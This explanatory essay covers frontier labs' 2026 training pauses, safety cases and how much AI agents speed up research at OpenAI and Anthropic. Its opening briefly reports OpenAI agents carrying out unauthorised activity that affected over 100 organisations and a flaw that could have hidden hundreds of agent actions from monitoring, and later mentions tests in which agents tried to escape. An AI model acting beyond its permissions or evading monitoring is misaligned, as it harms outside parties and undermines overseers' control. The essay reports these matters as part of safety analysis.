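In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised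 activity by its agents.

OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, existed by November, so the halt did not delay the series for long.

Anthropic has since slowed down without an incident prompting it. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the main training of its next model would start in January 2027 instead of November. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the reason is a higher standard of alignment and of security for the model's weights. Smaller research projects continue, and *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January.

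Anthropic is also trying out a limit on automated research itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making the next generation more capable. During that time, it may use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors. Two weeks seems short, given that OpenAI found its long-running model's faults only once people were using it.

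### Safety cases

OpenAI has also called for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which have to explain why precautions are enough rather than just list them.

One claim about a research agent might be that it cannot publish anything without permission. The supporting evidence would include the network settings, the agent's credentials, and the results of tests in which other agents tried to escape. The tests OpenAI ran before it resumed training could serve as such evidence, though an outsider would still need to check the repairs.

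The usual definition of a safety case concerns deployment, but most of the incidents of 2026 happened while developers were training or testing models. A safety case written only for the public release would have come too late to prevent them. Amodei's proposals for legislation would require a risk assessment when a company starts to train a new frontier model and again when it starts to use the model internally.

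## Measuring how much research gets faster

While OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training in 2026, their researchers kept giving agents more work. It is hard to tell how much this speeds up research, partly because people often confuse four measures:

| Measure | Example | How it can rise without faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use | Hours that agents run, or money spent on them | Agents take longer or fail more often |
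| Activity | Code merged, experiments run | The extra code and experiments lead nowhere |
| Unassisted success | Share of delegated tasks that agents complete without human help | Researchers delegate easier tasks |
| Pace of model improvement | Points gained per year on an index of benchmark scores | The company uses more computing power or tunes its models to the tests |

The pace of model improvement is the measure closest to what people want to know, but it can change for many reasons besides agents. OpenAI and Anthropic reported nearly all the figures below about themselves, and outsiders can't check most of them. METR made its own estimate for Anthropic, using data the company supplied.

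### Agent use and activity

OpenAI published a study of its own research organisation on 6 September 2026 and an update on 18 November. OpenAI found that the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. By October the median was $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff.

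OpenAI counts eight hours of a running agent as one agent-workday. In mid-August, it used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent that spends eight hours stuck in a loop also adds a workday, so Fortune (2026) was wrong to describe this as "more than three days of research output" for each day that people work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that more agent time produces proportionally more science. By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

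OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company had much more computing power by then, so it can't say how much of the increase came from agents. Other evidence suggests that agents save time on one narrow job, repairing broken experiments. Researchers asked fewer questions in an internal support channel, and attendance fell at several teams' help sessions. One of those teams stopped holding sessions so it could work on other improvements.

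Anthropic's best-known activity figure is the share of its merged code (code added to the company's shared programs) that Claude writes, which was about 80 percent by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This share doesn't show how much more code the company produces. The total could have grown fivefold, with people writing as much as before, or it could be unchanged, with people writing a fifth of what they used to.

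### How often agents succeed without help

In September, OpenAI used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

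This method's weaknesses are that another model judged success and that tasks with a clear outcome may be easier than the rest. The figures are therefore more informative about work that resembles the scored tasks than about open research questions.

The November update reports how often agents completed a task by themselves. Between March and October, OpenAI estimates, this rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two of these figures, and OpenAI's summary gives the others:

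| Task | Unassisted success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks, 58 percent of analysis tasks and 43 percent of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

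OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and inference code, and agents' success rates stay at 79 percent for monitoring and 25 percent for inference code. If monitoring grows from a fifth to two-fifths of the tasks, the average success rate rises from 36 to 47 percent, even though the agents haven't improved. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more, in which case the average understates the improvement. OpenAI could separate changes in delegation from improvements in the agents by testing old and new models on the same set of past tasks.

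### What a 46 percent success rate saves

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. The researcher catches every failure and then does the task by hand. With a 46 percent success rate, the expected human time is

0.5 + (1 − 0.46) · 3 = 2.12 hours,

which saves 29 percent. At March's rate of 23 percent, it would have been 2.81 hours, hardly worth the trouble. If checking takes c hours and the task takes T hours, delegating saves time only when the success rate is above c/T, which is one in six here. The kind of task also matters. With the same three hours and half an hour, a researcher would need 1.13 hours on average for a task with a 79 percent success rate and 2.75 hours for one with 25 percent.

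Undetected failures can cancel the time saved. If the researcher misses one failure in five, 0.54 × 0.2 ≈ 11 percent of all tasks end in an unnoticed error, and 19 percent of accepted results are wrong. The expected time falls to 1.80 hours because the researcher no longer redoes those tasks, but later experiments may rely on the wrong results. If each missed failure eventually adds 12 hours of work, the expected time rises to 3.09 hours, slightly more than doing everything by hand. The break-even point is about 11 hours per missed failure. A study that stopped timing when the researcher accepted a result would miss this later work, so the least careful checkers would appear the most productive.

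Researchers can also get more done by running several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four at the same time, and over a tenth had run at least 16. But someone has to check the results, and if each check takes half an hour, checking 16 results takes eight hours.

### What researchers report about ideas and speed

For the November update, OpenAI asked researchers to say who came up with the main ideas behind two of its models. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers working on pre-training (the first stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, Infobae reports, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring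 credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

These accounts fit the shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering well but chose weak experiments. They also suggest that the division of labour is beginning to change, at least in pre-training. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long. But the accounts depend on memory, and when an idea develops in a conversation, it is unclear who came up with it.

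OpenAI also asked 101 staff members what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. In separate questions, the median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount and 30 percent of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, the first answer would mean that agents make each person 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as productive. Nobody had to make the trade, though, so the answers may not match what staff would actually choose.

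Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May, partly for its sample size and how it framed the questions.

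People can even be wrong about whether a tool helps them at all. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards they estimated that the tools had saved them 20 percent of their time, but the tasks had taken 19 percent longer with them (abstract quoted in Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). The tools are now much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows that self-reports can be wrong by tens of percentage points.

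### The share of work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's share of its research work with its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

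In August 2026, 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that companies have no standard method for making such ratings and that using AI systems to judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Written records may also fail to show accurately who had an idea or found a mistake.

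Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure speed. If Claude takes over a task and needs as long as a person did, the index rises but the task is done no faster. The person is free for other work, so some gain is likely, but the 26 percent doesn't show how much. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic will let outside evaluators monitor the index. Their monitoring would help most if they rated a sample of the records themselves.

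### When only part of the work gets faster

A large speed-up in one kind of work has a limited effect on the whole. If a share f of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If agents speed up 60 percent of the work tenfold, the whole goes 1/(0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2 times as fast, and the 40 percent that people still do at the old speed takes up 87 percent of the remaining time. Infinitely fast agents would only raise the overall speed-up to 2.5.

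Anthropic has already met this limit. The Next Web reports that Claude writes code so fast that human review has become the constraint. Agents can help with review, but that makes undetected failures more likely. Faster coding also doesn't shorten training runs, so researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. The automated alignment researchers described earlier avoided both limits because their experiments were short and a program graded the results.

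The formula also shows how individuals can make a twelvefold gain while the company makes a much smaller one. If the twelvefold gain applied to 55 percent of the work that progress depends on, and nothing else got faster, the company would progress about twice as fast.

Thomas Kwa of METR uses the same reasoning in reverse, to infer from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers work. Suppose coding once took half of researchers' time and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. Even if writing code took no time, researchers could produce at most twice as much of it. A much larger increase would suggest that the other work has become faster too. Kwa stresses that this is his own opinion and that colleagues at METR disagree. The inference fails if the extra code is less useful. For example, a commenter on his post described how faster coding could let a team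 test more product ideas without finding good ones much more often.

### From "not yet by a factor of 2" to about twice

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

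METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

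A larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published the same day, 5 November. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which are similar to scored tasks.

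The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic adapted from Epoch's. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this speedup. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the effects of the different causes add up, a company now working at twice its old pace would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

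The estimate is sensitive to the choice of data. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use yet. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make current progress look fast by comparison.

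Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, but it uses free access to their models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

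METR's estimate overtakes the company's August claim. It is still the only outside estimate of its kind, and it covers one company.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Amodei argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down. METR's findings support his claim, but AI can contribute to its own development for years without progress continually accelerating.

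*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input to the system tomorrow, which has long been true of AI. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, requiring AI systems to be enough to make progress accelerate even if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, don't grow. The paper also disputes the common assumption that fully automating research would be enough to meet this condition.

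Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on which grows faster, the help from AI or the difficulty of the remaining problems. Suppose a model twice as capable lets a laboratory do 1.5 times as much research with the same people and chips, but each further improvement now takes twice as much research to find. The pace of improvement then falls to 1.5/2 = 75 percent of what it was, although AI is helping more than ever. If the better model allowed 2.5 times as much research, the pace would rise to 125 percent, and the next round would start from that faster pace.

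METR's evidence doesn't meet the stronger condition. It rules out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but computation presumably kept growing at its earlier rate. Showing that progress sustained itself would require finding a period in which progress accelerated while people and computing power stayed constant, or estimating the effect of each input separately.

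How much faster research gets from here depends on bottlenecks. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of uncertain index scores is weak support for that extrapolation, especially since Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of various bottlenecks.

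OpenAI's own index shows a smaller change. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on it since August 2025, while Epoch estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17 percent higher, but the two cover different periods. Most of the increase in agent use at OpenAI came after May 2026, so its effect on finished models may not appear in the index yet.

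Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the forecasts themselves, many of which extrapolate METR's time horizons. He argues that such benchmarks favour tasks with a clear result, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October than would be predicted by METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress.

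The gap is large. In June, Anthropic reported METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, but in October OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of success and from the changes in delegation that OpenAI warns about. If researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length, the horizon measured on real work will lag behind the agents' ability.

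Naam's choice of an 80 percent success rate also affects the result. A rough calculation from OpenAI's November figures shows how much. It assumes that the two groups of tasks take three and six hours on average, and that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by a constant amount each time task length doubles.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
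| 50% | 54 minutes | 141 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50 percent, the horizon doubles about every five months, whereas at 80 percent it hardly grows. The lengths in the bottom row are far below the two-hour minimum in the data, so they are only illustrative. But the pattern is plausible if agents have learned to complete some long tasks while still failing unpredictably on short ones. The 50 percent horizon better indicates what agents can speed up when a program can catch failures with little effort. When people have to check the work and a missed failure has serious consequences, Naam's 80 percent threshold is more relevant, and may even be too low.
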